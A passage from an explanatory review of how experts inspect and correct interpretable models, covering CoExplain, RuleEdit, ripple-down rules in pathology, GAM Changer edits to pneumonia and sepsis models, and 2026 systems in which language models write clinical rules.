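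That may be part of the reason, but the groups were also predicting the output of different models. The editors' model was built from rules they had just written or approved, while the readers' model was a network whose training data conflicted with the guideline they had just studied. One editor explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." An editor could also score well just by giving their own opinion about each patient, because the model now matched that opinion.

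A fairer test would count only the cases where the model's output differs from the participant's own answer. A doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous but correctly predicts that the Pittsburgh model will output "low risk" has understood the model. If the model had been edited to match the doctor's belief, the doctor could predict "high risk" without looking at the rules.

An expert with a high score would still benefit when working with the model they edited, because they could anticipate its advice. Their colleagues would not have this advantage, and the study did not test how well people predict a model that someone else edited.

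One student's complaint suggests another reason for the low scores in that group. The student thought it made no sense that having more bedrooms, a test at the end of the tree, led to a low price. But that test applies only to the houses that reach it, and among houses of similar size, more bedrooms may mean smaller rooms. The hospital's 2.4% line also looks wrong to anyone who forgets the line above it. A student who could edit the tree might have "corrected" the bedroom test.

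### What the edits did to accuracy

The researchers also tested the final models on both parts of the data. These are averages over the three tasks:

| | Accuracy on the network's original data | Accuracy on data matching the guideline | Edits separating the tree from the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% | 13.7 |
| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% | 3.1 |
| Edited with AI help | 69.9% | 75.7% | 6.6 |

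Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 points on the original data and raised it by 22 points on the guideline data. With AI help, the loss was 9 points and the gain was 26. Based on these averages, hand editing would raise overall accuracy only if at least 47% of future cases resembled the guideline data, compared with 26% for editing with AI help.

Chen and colleagues designed the guideline to imitate partial, textbook-like knowledge, and the original data to stand for real-world practice. On that interpretation, the students who edited by hand made the model better on cases that follow the textbook but worse on the cases it would meet in practice. But if a hospital trained a model on men and now wants to use it for women, the guideline data would stand for the women, and the model's performance on that data would be what matters.

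The students were given the guideline tree as a starting point, so they needed no knowledge of their own to move the model towards it. The results show that people can transfer a rule they have been given into a model, which is useful when a policy changes, but they are weak evidence that an expert's own ideas would improve a model. The effect on guideline accuracy also varied between tasks and was not significant overall.

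AI help seemed to save work. Students with AI help averaged 9 edits in 3.4 minutes, while those editing by hand averaged 14 edits in 7.2 minutes. However, the 14 students who edited by hand appear to be the same ones whose earlier session guided the design of CoExplain. The researchers asked them to think aloud while editing in that session, which could have slowed them down.

Students accepted about 90% of the program's suggested edits, probably partly out of deference. One student let the program replace a whole tree because "the AI will just give me a better one". Others were more selective, and one objected to a large change in a cholesterol threshold. On the income task, a third student's first tree was 66.0% accurate on the training data, and the program raised this to 71.8%. The student's next changes lowered it to 68.6%, and after two more rounds of help it reached 73.8%.

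Another way to correct a network is to label cases and retrain it. In a simulation of the heart task, this method needed labels for 148 of 460 cases to match the average result with CoExplain. The researchers estimate that labeling them would take a person about 16 minutes. The comparison favors editing, though, because the students could read and directly copy the guideline tree that produced the simulated labels.

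### Using rules as a second opinion

Rules can also help people catch a network's mistakes without changing the network. Lee and Teo tested this in *RuleEdit* with nine therapists experienced in stroke rehabilitation and 12 less experienced health workers and students. Participants watched videos of stroke patients bringing a cup to the mouth. They judged each patient's range of motion and whether the patient compensated for weakness, for example by leaning the trunk.

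A neural network suggested a grade for the movement in each video, along with its confidence and the three features that mattered most. The researchers added three simple rules alongside it, each using two thresholds on one measurement to sort movements into three grades. As an invented example, a rule might give one grade if the wrist comes within 10 cm of the head, another if it comes within 25 cm, and a third if it stays farther away. The program learned the thresholds from data and displayed a warning when a rule's grade contradicted the network's.

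Each participant judged 14 cases with the network's ordinary advice and 14 with that advice plus warnings. In each set, the network was correct on ten cases and wrong on four.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Accepted correct advice | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 41.6% | 62.1% |
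| Changed a correct answer to a wrong one | 12.7% | 4.7% |

This result is much better than those of the two experiments with Anchors, where rules did not significantly improve people's decisions. The likely reason is that an Anchors rule explains the model's prediction, which gives people a reason to accept the prediction even when it is wrong. The rules in RuleEdit are independent of the network, so when the two disagree, people have a reason to look at the video again. Participants still accepted 38% of the wrong advice.

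Both groups did better with warnings. Therapists reached 83.4%, compared with 70.2% without warnings, and the others reached 81.0%, compared with 69.4%. The therapists also rejected wrong advice more often (56.1% instead of 42.3%), but with nine people this difference was not significant.

The warnings may have worked mainly because they came from a better model than the network. In Lee and Teo's tests, the top three rules had F1 scores of about 0.91, while the network averaged about 0.82. The rules' score may be inflated, since the researchers picked them by their performance on held-out data. If the gap is real, the first thing to try would be using the rules without the network.

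Disagreement with the rules was a better sign of the network's mistakes (PR-AUC 0.64) than disagreement among three versions of the network (0.52) or measures based on the network's own uncertainty (below 0.50). Participants saw the network's confidence in both conditions, so the warnings helped beyond what that confidence provided. But nobody saw an equally accurate warning without a rule attached, so the experiment can't show whether being able to read the rules mattered.

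### Edits that help one patient and hurt others

In the second phase, participants corrected labels, chose rules and moved thresholds for particular patients. The network's weights stayed frozen. The program averaged the network's probabilities with those from the rules, counting each equally. If the network gave a 60% probability to "poor movement" and three edited rules each gave 20%, the combined figure would be (60 + 20 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4 = 30%. Together, the three rules can therefore override the network's prediction.

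Participants saw a preview before accepting an edit. The simple version showed the predicted change in performance. The richer version added a map that placed similar patients close together and showed how the patients and the center of each grade would move after the edit.

| Change in performance, in percentage points | Simple preview | Richer preview |
|---|---|---|
| For the patient concerned | +11.5 | +36.4 |
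| When pooled across patients | +2.4 | −5.1 |

An edit that helps one patient could hurt others. For example, a limit on the distance between wrist and head that suits a tall patient may be wrong for a short one. Lee and Teo think compensation varies especially widely between patients. When they retrained the network on everyone's corrected labels, its performance rose by at most about 2 points on range of motion but fell by about 15 on compensation.

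The gain for individual patients may be smaller than it looks. Participants worked on cases where they disagreed with the network or where it was wrong, so these patients had the most room for improvement. The dataset has 300 videos of 15 stroke patients, or about 20 each, so even if the test used all of a patient's videos, a gain of 36 points would be only about seven videos.

With the richer preview, the less experienced participants also gained more than the therapists for the individual patient (38.9 points against 33.9) and lost more across patients (6.5 against 3.0). If the individual gains came from clinical insight, the therapists should have gained more. The pattern looks more like overfitting, in which people fit a rule so closely to a few videos that it works less well elsewhere.

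The map may have encouraged this. After an edit, the program redraws the map from the resulting labels, using a method that tends to place cases with the same label close together, so even a bad edit could produce a neat map. With the simple preview, the therapists' pooled edits had raised performance by 5.6 points.

A clinic could avoid the pooled loss by applying each edited rule only to the patient it was written for, but then the edit would not affect predictions for new patients. Models like the one in Leiden are used to make predictions for new patients, so the pooled result is the one that matters. An expert who edits such a model should see how the change affects other patients before accepting it.

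### Laying corrections over a model

A bank or hospital may need to change a model's decisions before it has the data to retrain the model. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that stores people's corrections in a separate layer without changing the model.

Daly and colleagues give the example of a loan model that approves certain applicants over 30, at a bank that has just lowered the age limit to 26. A manager changes the age in the displayed rule. When a 28-year-old applies and the model rejects the application, the program changes the applicant's age to 31 and runs the model again. If the model now approves the loan, age was the reason for the rejection, so the program approves the loan. If the model still rejects it, the applicant probably has another problem, such as debt, and the rejection stands. Daly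 and colleagues call this a soft constraint. With a hard constraint, the program follows the manager's rule whatever the model predicts.

The asthma rule shows why the choice between soft and hard constraints matters. If a doctor changed "asthma means low risk" to "asthma means high risk", a program using a soft constraint would remove asthma from the patient's record and run the model again. Like deleting the rule, this would cancel the misleading benefit of asthma but add no risk for having it. Only the hard constraint would treat asthma as high risk, as the doctor intended.

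In the experiments, a simulated user supplied corrections from rules learned on the complete dataset, including the cases later used for testing, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a real user would achieve. On four public datasets, soft constraints generally improved the model between rounds of retraining. Hard constraints did better on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine who has won. They also did better when the model had learned from only 2% of the data, because rerunning a poor model helps little.

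Daly and colleagues assume that corrections never conflict, which would be hard to guarantee if several doctors wrote them. Their program checks the stored corrections one at a time and stops when one produces the intended change. If two corrections did conflict, the outcome could again depend on an order users can't see. The researchers recommend that a fuller version analyze conflicts and show users which other rules an edit affects.

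Another approach is to change the training data and retrain the model. *AIMEE* (2022) presents a tool that does this for loan approvals and similar decisions. When users edit a rule, the tool alters the training data to match, and the retrained model reflects the change. In the loan example, this could mean relabelling some past applicants aged 27 to 30 as approved.

*AIMEE* (Piorkowski, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies of the tool, with 23 participants in total. Participants interpreted the rules correctly and described where rules helped and where they did not. The tool is for people who build models, so these results provide little evidence about whether a clinician could use it without a developer's help.

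### Giving an expert's rules to the learning program

Experts can also write rules before the program learns its own. Nair (2023), in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input*, uses rule sets for one class only, which need no order. The program looks for the set with the lowest cost, within a limit on length:

cost = missed cases + false alarms + penalty × number of expert rules left out

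The penalty for dropping an expert's rule is a chosen fraction of the number of cases. With 1,000 patients and a fraction of 0.05, the program drops a rule only if including it would add more than 50 mistakes. A false alarm counts as one mistake for each rule that causes it.

In the invented hospital, suppose the doctors propose a rule predicting that patients with high urea who are 75 or older will come back. The rule finds 24 of the patients who came back and raises 26 false alarms, a net increase of two mistakes. The program would not add this rule on its own, but would keep it if the doctors asked. A rule predicting that everyone aged 75 or older will come back would find 30 patients and raise 270 false alarms. The program would reject that rule because it adds a net 240 mistakes. Unlike deleting a rule and relearning, this method lets experts keep a rule that slightly increases mistakes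 on the data, and the size of the penalty sets how large an increase they will accept.

Nair first tested the method on finished games of tic-tac-toe, in which eight rules cover every way for X to win. The program had a median accuracy of 59% when trained on only 5% of the training data. Adding all eight rules raised this to 100%, and adding some of them gave results in between. This shows that correct rules can make up for missing data, though doctors' rules are rarely as certain as the rules of a game.

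The medical test predicted 30-day survival for 1,783 intensive care admissions with suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Adding a rule based on medical guidance did not reduce accuracy, and it brought the models closer to that guidance. No clinicians took part, and Nair warns that the example model has not been clinically validated.

The example shows how expert knowledge can change when someone turns it into a rule. Under the medical guidance, doctors should not give drugs for severe sepsis before those for mild sepsis. But the model didn't account for the timing of drugs, so the rule became "if the patient received both kinds of drug, the patient survives". This rule may predict survival for the wrong reason, because a patient who dies early has less time to receive a second drug. The children's transplant rules had the same problem with platelet recovery.

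### Who should choose the thresholds?

People often know which features matter without knowing what thresholds to set. The 14 students who first tried editing trees by hand asked for help with thresholds more than almost anything else. One wanted to know the normal resting blood pressure. Many tried one number after another to see whether accuracy rose, and some gave up on their trees and started again. In the main study, a pharmacy student accepted the program's threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar.

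The loan manager in the example from Daly and colleagues does not have this difficulty, because the bank has set the limit at 26. The heart rate at which the risk of disease rises, however, has to be estimated from data. It therefore makes sense for people to set thresholds that come from a policy or a medical guideline, and for the program to suggest the others. The mining examples in *GuideR* support this division of work.

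A clinician still needs to check the suggested number because it may reflect a quirk of the data, as the limit for the oxygen ratio did in Boston. Practicing clinicians may need less help than students with familiar measurements, but these experiments did not test that.

### Has anyone compared editing a set with editing a list?

None of these experiments compares people who edit an unordered rule set with people who edit a rule list. In CoExplain, each case follows one path through a tree, so the tree's rules cannot overlap. Changing a test near the top can change which cases reach the tests below, much as it can in a rule list. Chen and colleagues leave rule sets for future work.

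The rules in RuleEdit have no order, but each one tests a single measurement and applies to every patient, so participants never had to work out which patients met several conditions at once. Nair's rule sets are unordered and can overlap, but nobody edited them in an experiment. The Leiden pilot used a truly unordered rule set, but it had one expert and no ordered list for comparison.

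## Do experts need unordered rules in order to correct a model?

Experts can correct a model without unordered rules. Pathologists have corrected ordered rules in their routine work since the early 1990s, and physicians have edited a risk model that contains no rules. Other features can therefore make a model easy to correct.

### Adding an exception for one case

A pathology laboratory tests blood and other samples, and often adds a comment to help the doctor who ordered the tests. In the 1980s, a research group in Sydney maintained an expert system that wrote such comments, and found its rules frustrating to keep up to date. Paul Compton and his colleagues developed ripple-down rules in response. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces the method to how the experts behaved. They looked at a case, gave a conclusion and, if asked, pointed to features of the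 case that justified it, and the method requires nothing more from an expert.

Richards explains the method with animals. Suppose the program has the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog". An expert wrote this rule after seeing a frog, and the program stored that frog with the rule. Then a toad arrives. It croaks, so the program calls it a frog. The expert enters "toad" and has to pick a feature that the toad has and the stored frog lacks. Both animals reproduce in water, so that feature won't do, but the toad's short back legs will. The program puts the new rule under the old one and stores the toad with it:

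```
IF it croaks                        THEN frog   (stored case: the frog)
    EXCEPT IF back legs are short   THEN toad   (stored case: the toad)
```

The expert doesn't have to decide where the new rule belongs, because it always goes under the rule that gave the wrong answer. The frog rule stays as it is, and the expert doesn't have to reread the other rules. Order still matters, since an exception overrides the rule above it, but the exception can only affect animals that the program would otherwise have called frogs because they croak.

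The invented hospital could use the same method to correct rule A, which gives everyone with high urea a 30% risk of readmission. If the doctors added "except if age is 75 or more, risk is 48%", the prediction would change only for the 50 patients with both risk factors. In a truly unordered rule set, adding a rule for these patients left their prediction at 14.7%. But the other 150 patients with high urea would still get 30%, although their actual rate is 24%, because ripple-down rules do not recalculate anything from data.

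*Paul Compton's home page* describes the aim as changing a program without degrading its "previous competence". The stored cases help with this but cannot guarantee it, because the program stores a case only when it leads to a new rule. If the program has correctly identified 500 other frogs, the new rule is not checked against them, and any with unusually short back legs will now be classified as toads. The expert will discover the mistake only if someone checks the program's answer for one of those frogs.

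A later version of the method allows several conclusions for one case, so a laboratory report can comment on both thyroid function and cholesterol. Rules at the same level are not ranked, and the program gives the conclusion of every branch that applies. Because the method does not have to merge these conclusions into one risk, it avoids the difficulty TURS has with overlapping rules. But an expert may have to make the same correction twice. If one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet of flies, the expert has to add an exception to both for a toad that croaks and eats flies. Richards reports that commercial programs can copy an exception automatically, and that two or three corrections are usually enough to make a rule precise.

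### Thousands of rules, a minute or two each

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book about the method, it started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. A doctor training in chemical pathology wrote the rules. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist then checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it after installing a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

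Members of the PEIRS group then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, which sells a program named RippleDown. The appendix reports more than 800 rule bases at over 90 sites. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training, and the largest rule base has about 16,000 rules. Another grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, so each rule took at most about two minutes on average.

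*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which Compton wrote with three colleagues, shows from the company's logs that experts kept adding rules for years and could do so quickly however large or old the rule base was. This is impressive, because a printed list of 3,000 rules would be almost impossible to edit by hand. But the measured times cover only writing the rule, which starts after a pathologist has noticed that a comment is wrong and knows which features of the case matter.

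Most of these figures come from people with an interest in the product. According to the appendix, Compton owns a small share of the company, and many of the appendix's figures come from the company's website.

### How often are the comments wrong?

*Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013), published by the company behind RippleDown, analyzes 7.5 million reports from six months in 2011, covering 12 laboratories and 185 rule bases. The laboratories sent out 85.4% of the reports without anyone checking them. Staff checked the other 1.1 million or so and changed 9.7% of them, about 106,000.

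The 9.7% is the share of checked reports that were changed, which is not the same as the error rate. It includes reports in which someone only adjusted the wording, and reports with internal notes that staff were supposed to remove before sending. It leaves out mistakes that the checkers missed and those in reports nobody checked. Compton suggests counting new rules instead, since a senior expert adds one only when the advice for similar patients should change. Experts wrote rules for 3.5% of the changed reports, or 0.3% of all checked reports. This figure excludes trivial changes, but it still counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed and considered worth a rule.

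The history of one rule base shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. At first, staff changed about 7% of the reports they checked. After an expert added seven rules, they changed almost none. The rate later rose, and experts added another 43 rules. It then fell to zero without any further rules. Compton thinks the staff had decided their small changes were not worth making. They might also have become used to the program and read the reports less carefully.

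The laboratories could estimate the error rate better by using the program's existing random selection feature. For each type of report, the pathologist sets the percentage that can go out unchecked, and the program randomly selects the rest for a person to check. An outside pathologist could write comments for a random sample of reports before seeing the program's comments. This still would not produce a single correct error rate, because experts disagree. In two studies of Valab, a program that selects laboratory results for manual checking, individual experts would have released from 75% to 95% of the same reports unchecked.

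### What ripple-down rules lack

RippleDown's rules come from experts, not from data on patients' outcomes. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *Knowledge Builder User Guide Ver 8.2* (2021) states that the program contains no clinical information and that experts at each site decide its criteria. A rule therefore records what a pathologist would write about a patient, whether or not the patient's outcome would support it. If a cardiologist in the 1980s had written a rule against beta-blockers for heart failure, checking it against the stored cases would not have revealed the mistake, because the same cardiologist had supplied their conclusions.

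Ripple-down rules also depend on someone being able to see that a conclusion is wrong. A pathologist can read a comment about a patient's thyroid results and disagree with it at once, but a doctor can't do the same with a predicted 10% risk of readmission. If the patient comes back, the prediction may still have been right, since a 10% risk means that about one in ten such patients will come back. To find out that 10% is wrong, the hospital has to count outcomes in a group of patients. Programs that learn rules from data do this, but ripple-down rules don't.

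Experts can add ripple-down rules on top of a learned model. Compton describes systems in which the learned model's prediction stands unless an expert has written an exception for that kind of case. Daly and colleagues also stored corrections in a separate layer, but ripple-down systems check each new correction against earlier cases. This approach works best where an expert can recognize a mistake in a single case, such as a duplicate invoice.

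Another weakness is that a large set of ripple-down rules is hard to read. In one of Richards' examples, the rule for a panther only adds that the animal is black. Readers must work out from the rule's position that the animal also has black spots and does not croak. Rule lists have the same problem, but exceptions make it worse because they change which cases an earlier rule covers. The frog rule, for example, no longer applies to all croaking animals, only to those without short back legs. Mistaken rules also remain in place, with exceptions underneath to cancel them. Richards used a mathematical technique to generate an overview of the concepts in a finished rule base, which suggests that the rules alone do not provide a good one.

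A pathologist can therefore correct a rule base of 16,000 rules without understanding it as a whole. This works for someone who corrects mistakes as they appear, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to find a dangerous rule before the program gives any advice.

### Editing curves instead of rules

A generalized additive model, like the one Caruana and colleagues applied to the pneumonia data, is much easier to inspect as a whole. It adds up the values from its risk curves:

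log-odds of the outcome = starting value + value from the age curve + value from the temperature curve + …

The curves have no order, since adding them in a different order gives the same total.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves on a screen. The user selects part of a curve, then drags it up or down or applies one of several tools. The researchers tried the program on two medical models with two physicians from their own team.

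| Tool | What it does to the selected part | One of the team's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolate | draws a straight line between its ends | smoothed a jump in pneumonia risk between ages 81 and 87 |
| Align | sets it to the value at one edge, or to the average | raised pneumonia risk for patients over 100 |
| Make monotonic | changes it as little as possible so that it only rises or only falls | removed dips in sepsis risk between 104 and 105.5°F |
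| Delete | sets its effect to zero | removed the effect of asthma on pneumonia risk |

One model used the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. It gave children with a temperature of 103 to 104°F a slightly lower risk than those who were a little cooler. A physician on the team worried that this dip would make sick children look healthier than they were, and flattened it. The physician said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

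Some irregular parts of the curves were justified. The risk stayed level across a range of moderately fast breathing rates, and the physician kept this plateau rather than replace it with a straight line. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings. The lowest were probably measurement errors, but a false alarm seemed better than missing a child with sepsis. The edits therefore reflected both medical knowledge and a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

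This model had learned to predict whether doctors had treated a child for sepsis, not whether the child had it. The researchers suspect that doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring down a fever, and this delay may explain the dip. If so, the physician was right to remove it, but testing the edited model on the same records could make the edit look like a mistake.

### The asthma pattern again

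The other model used the 14,199 Pittsburgh pneumonia records. This time a machine-learning researcher made the edits after discussing them with a physician. The model predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger. Perhaps people who live that long are unusually robust, but there were too few of them to be sure. The physicians did not want to deny very old people care because of a doubtful pattern, so the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients.

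GAM Changer shows the effect of an edit immediately. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this edit affected 28 and made the model wrongly predict death for two more survivors, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The program also compares the affected patients with everyone else, and a disproportionate number of them were women. Users can undo any edit, record their reasons for it, and check the results separately for groups such as women. They have to review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

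The team then set the effect of asthma to zero, so asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit and acknowledge that asthma perhaps ought to raise the risk. They could drag the value above zero, but someone would have to decide how far, which can't be determined from the hospital records. They describe no edits to chronic lung disease or chest pain, which had the same suspicious pattern in the 2015 model. The predicted risk for someone with both asthma and chronic lung disease could still be too low.

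### Have the edits been useful?

In a test of GAM Changer, seven data scientists each spent about an hour editing a model of loan repayment rather than a medical model. All seven gave the tool the highest score for being enjoyable to use, and they rated it 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use. They had volunteered through the website of a software library for additive models, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most users would be.

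The seven participants disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that people with very little debt were less likely to repay a loan. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with credit. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they wanted a simpler relationship and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. The first also warned about irresponsible edits: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

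Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. That would be a much better test than accuracy on old records, which hardly changes when someone edits a small part of one curve. Their 2022 results show that physicians can find and change patterns they object to, but not that the changes help patients.

### An edit to a curve reaches more people

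An edit to a curve affects every patient in the selected range, whatever their other features. Suppose the invented hospital uses the weighted model with no separate rule for patients who have both risk factors. The model predicts a 37% risk for patients who have high urea and are 75 or older, but 48% of them came back. If the doctors raise the value for old age until the prediction reaches 48%, the predicted risk for the 250 older patients with normal urea also rises, from 4.6% to about 7%. Only 2.4% of those patients came back, so the edit worsens an existing overestimate for five times as many people as it helps.

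The doctors could avoid this by adding a term for the combination of age and urea and changing only that term. But they would first have to realize that the combination was the problem, which the age curve alone does not show. With ripple-down rules, they would start from a patient with both risk factors, and the method would automatically place the exception under the rule for high urea.

Curves are better for corrections that apply across a whole range, such as fixing the drop in risk after age 100. An edit to the curve changes the log-odds by the same amount for every patient in the same short age interval, so the doctors can predict the direction of each change without knowing anything else about the patient. The change in percentage points still depends on the patient's original risk. For example, doubling the odds raises a 5% risk to 9.5% and a 30% risk to 46%.

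### What makes a model easy to correct?

Experts do not seem to need unordered rules in order to correct a model. Pathologists have added thousands of exceptions to ordered rules. A lack of order also does not guarantee that an edit will affect only a few patients. The curves in an additive model have no order, yet an edit to one of them can affect a large share of patients. In a truly unordered rule set, the most natural correction, adding a more specific rule, may have no effect.

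Ripple-down rules are easy to correct mainly because an exception affects only the patients who were getting the disputed conclusion from one rule, so the pathologist only has to think about those patients. The check against stored cases also helps stop the pathologist from accidentally undoing an earlier decision. However, such a check should prompt a second look rather than block the edit. A check against the Pittsburgh outcomes would have counted against removing the asthma pattern, because the pattern was true of those patients.

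It also helps experts to see the effect of an edit, provided the display includes the right people. When the team edited the model for patients over 100, GAM Changer drew attention to the affected women, whom the team might otherwise not have considered. In RuleEdit, people with the richer preview improved predictions for the patient they were working on but made predictions worse across patients.

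Order matters more when an expert reviews rules before anyone uses them. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* reports that medical experts found seven learned rules easy to interpret and considered six of them reasonable and useful. They could judge each rule separately because the program had only two classes to predict, which made the order of the rules irrelevant. A review should work this way. However, the experts did not see an ordered version for comparison, so the study can't show how much the lack of order helped. The rule set also didn't have to be truly unordered, because rules for one of the two classes are enough.

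This ranking of limited reach, checks and order is a judgment, because nobody in these projects removed the features one at a time to see which mattered most. A designer could also combine these features. A program could learn a truly unordered rule set for experts to review, then let them attach exceptions to individual rules and show which patients each exception affects. The model would no longer be truly unordered, but readers would see each exception directly under the rule it overrides.

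## Can language models write rules that experts then check?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write a readable medical rule in seconds. They have learned from text that includes a lot of medicine, so they can suggest high urea as a warning sign without seeing any patient records. This could spare experts from writing the rules themselves, which is the hardest part of the work. In the cancer app study, a medical expert's handwritten rules matched none of the unplanned visits.

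Several systems from 2026 use some version of the same loop:

1. A language model proposes a rule or an edit.
2. Ordinary code applies it to past records and counts the mistakes.
3. The results go back to the language model, which tries again.
4. An expert may review the rules that are left.

The first three steps can run without anyone present. The papers say least about the fourth.

### Ten versions of one program

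*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two tables. A statistics program produces the first, which summarizes each feature in the training data and how strongly it relates to the outcome. A language model produces the second from only the column names and a description of the task. This table lists for each feature an expected effect, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and a level of confidence. The researchers call this step a "medical knowledge probe", but no medical expert takes part in it.

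The language model then turns both tables into a short computer program, which can be a chain of if-else branches or a points score. Each branch must have a comment giving a medical reason. Code runs the program on the training patients. The language model then receives a sample of the patients the program got wrong, a separate sample of those it got right before the last edit but wrong after it, and every earlier version of the program. It may adjust one or two thresholds or weights, or add or remove at most two rules.

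The system keeps every version that runs, even if it is worse than the one before, then picks the one that scores best on a separate set of validation patients. From then on, the rules make predictions without the language model. In one example, the first version correctly identified about 95% of positive cases but only about 15% of negative ones. The system chose the tenth version, which was better balanced.

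A reviewer could use this history to see what each edit changed, the stated reason for it and which patients it harmed. But Xu and colleagues do not describe any clinician reviewing the rules, so nobody knows how much the history helps.

They compared their method with ten others, including CORELS, which learns rule lists without a language model, and XGBoost. One task was to predict depression from blood chemistry, and the other used a private intensive care database. Half of the test patients were positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

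| Accuracy | Depression, 10 training cases | Depression, 3,000 | Intensive care, 10 | Intensive care, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Heuristic Learning | 53.3% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| CORELS | 47.8% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 71.3% |
| XGBoost | 52.9% | 67.1% | 51.9% | 75.2% |

The clearest success is the intensive care result with ten training cases, where the method was more accurate than all ten competitors. Medical knowledge seems to have helped there, because accuracy was only 57.1% without the language model's table. With 3,000 cases, the rules were slightly more accurate on both tasks without that table.

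Xu and colleagues emphasize F1 scores, which make the method look better. On these test sets, a program that called everyone positive would get an F1 score of 0.667. On the depression task, the method scored lower than that with every amount of training data, ranging from 0.587 to 0.623.

The method also seemed to work better when one outcome was rare in the training data. When the 3,000 training cases had one positive intensive care case for every 50 negative ones, it caught 61% of the positive test cases, while XGBoost caught 4%. But XGBoost flagged patients only when it predicted a risk of at least 50%, which it will seldom do after training on such data. Lowering that cut-off would have been an easy fix. The language model also had instructions not to give nearly everyone the same answer.

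The choice of language model also affects the rules. On the depression task, rules written with GPT-5.5 correctly identified 90% of positive cases and 19% of negative ones, while rules written with Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 72% and 50%. A hospital that switched to a newer language model would therefore need to review the rules again.

Xu and colleagues argue that medically unreasonable rules are unlikely to stay hidden, because they usually cause visible errors on the training data. That is true of a threshold the language model has made up, but the asthma rule fitted the data, so it would have passed every automatic test in this loop.

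### Checklists with at most six rules

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) restricts the language model much more. Its system, AgentScore, builds checklists like the ones doctors already use at the bedside. Each checklist has at most six yes-or-no rules, in no particular order and worth one point each, and flags patients whose total reaches a cut-off.

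The language model receives feature names and summary statistics but no individual records. It must propose rules in fixed forms, such as a threshold, a range or a ratio of two measurements. Code rejects any rule that has an ROC-AUC below 0.60 on its own, along with near-duplicates of earlier rules. The language model then judges whether each remaining rule makes clinical sense. It can reject a rule at this stage but not rewrite it. Finally, it suggests combinations of rules, and code scores them on patient data.

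A yes-or-no rule meets the 0.60 limit only if the share of patients it covers is at least 20 percentage points higher among those with the outcome than among the rest. It must therefore cover at least a fifth of the patients who had the outcome. A rare condition can't become a rule of its own, even if it is very dangerous, so an expert reviewing the finished checklist also has to consider what is missing.

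The checklists had an average ROC-AUC of 0.71 across eight hospital prediction tasks. FasterRisk, which learns points scores without a language model, averaged 0.68, and small decision trees averaged 0.73. Testing the rules on data evidently helped a great deal, because the average fell to 0.59 when the language model wrote checklists without it.

The format also lets a narrower rule add to a broader one, which does not happen in a truly unordered rule set. For example, a checklist for people with cystic fibrosis gives one point if lung function is at most 50% of the predicted value and another if it is at most 30%, so someone at 25% gets both.

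Eighteen practicing clinicians compared four AgentScore checklists with matching FasterRisk scores, and in 81% of their judgments they preferred to deploy the checklist. The researchers had told them to assume that both were equally accurate, so their preference is evidence about the format. Nobody asked the clinicians to find or correct a bad rule. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the clinicians apparently rated a different version of FasterRisk from the one AgentScore had beaten in the accuracy tests. They objected to weights such as +3 and +5, but in those tests the researchers had limited FasterRisk to weights of −1, 0 and +1.

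### Can a model's plausibility check replace an expert's?

One of AgentScore's published checklists predicts which heart failure patients will die in hospital. It gives a point for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, but only between 1.5 and 5.0. A patient whose creatinine rises from 4.9 to 5.1 loses the point, which could take the total below the cut-off of three. White blood cell count has a similar upper limit, so a count of 15 earns a point but a count of 25 doesn't. There may be a reason for the creatinine limit, such as high levels in stable patients on regular dialysis, but the checklist doesn't include one. Both rules passed the language model's plausibility check, though many doctors would have asked about them.

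Reviewers can also miss a problem with a rule because the rule looks sensible. The checklist for acute kidney injury gives a point for high creatinine. But the researchers counted a diagnosis at any time during the hospital stay, so some patients may already have had the injury when staff took the blood sample. For them, the rule detects an existing injury instead of predicting one. A reviewer needs to know how the researchers defined the outcome to notice this, but the plausibility check receives only the rule and summaries of its features.

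Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues did not test AgentScore without the plausibility check, so the check's contribution is unknown. In the main experiments, GPT-5 both proposed the rules and judged them. If it is wrong about a disease, it is likely to make the same mistake in both steps.

A language model might well have flagged the asthma rule as wrong, because textbooks describe the danger of asthma. But a model trained on older textbooks might also have rejected a true rule about beta-blockers and heart failure. The local expert has an advantage when the answer depends on how a particular hospital works, such as whether its doctors skip a blood test when a patient looks well.

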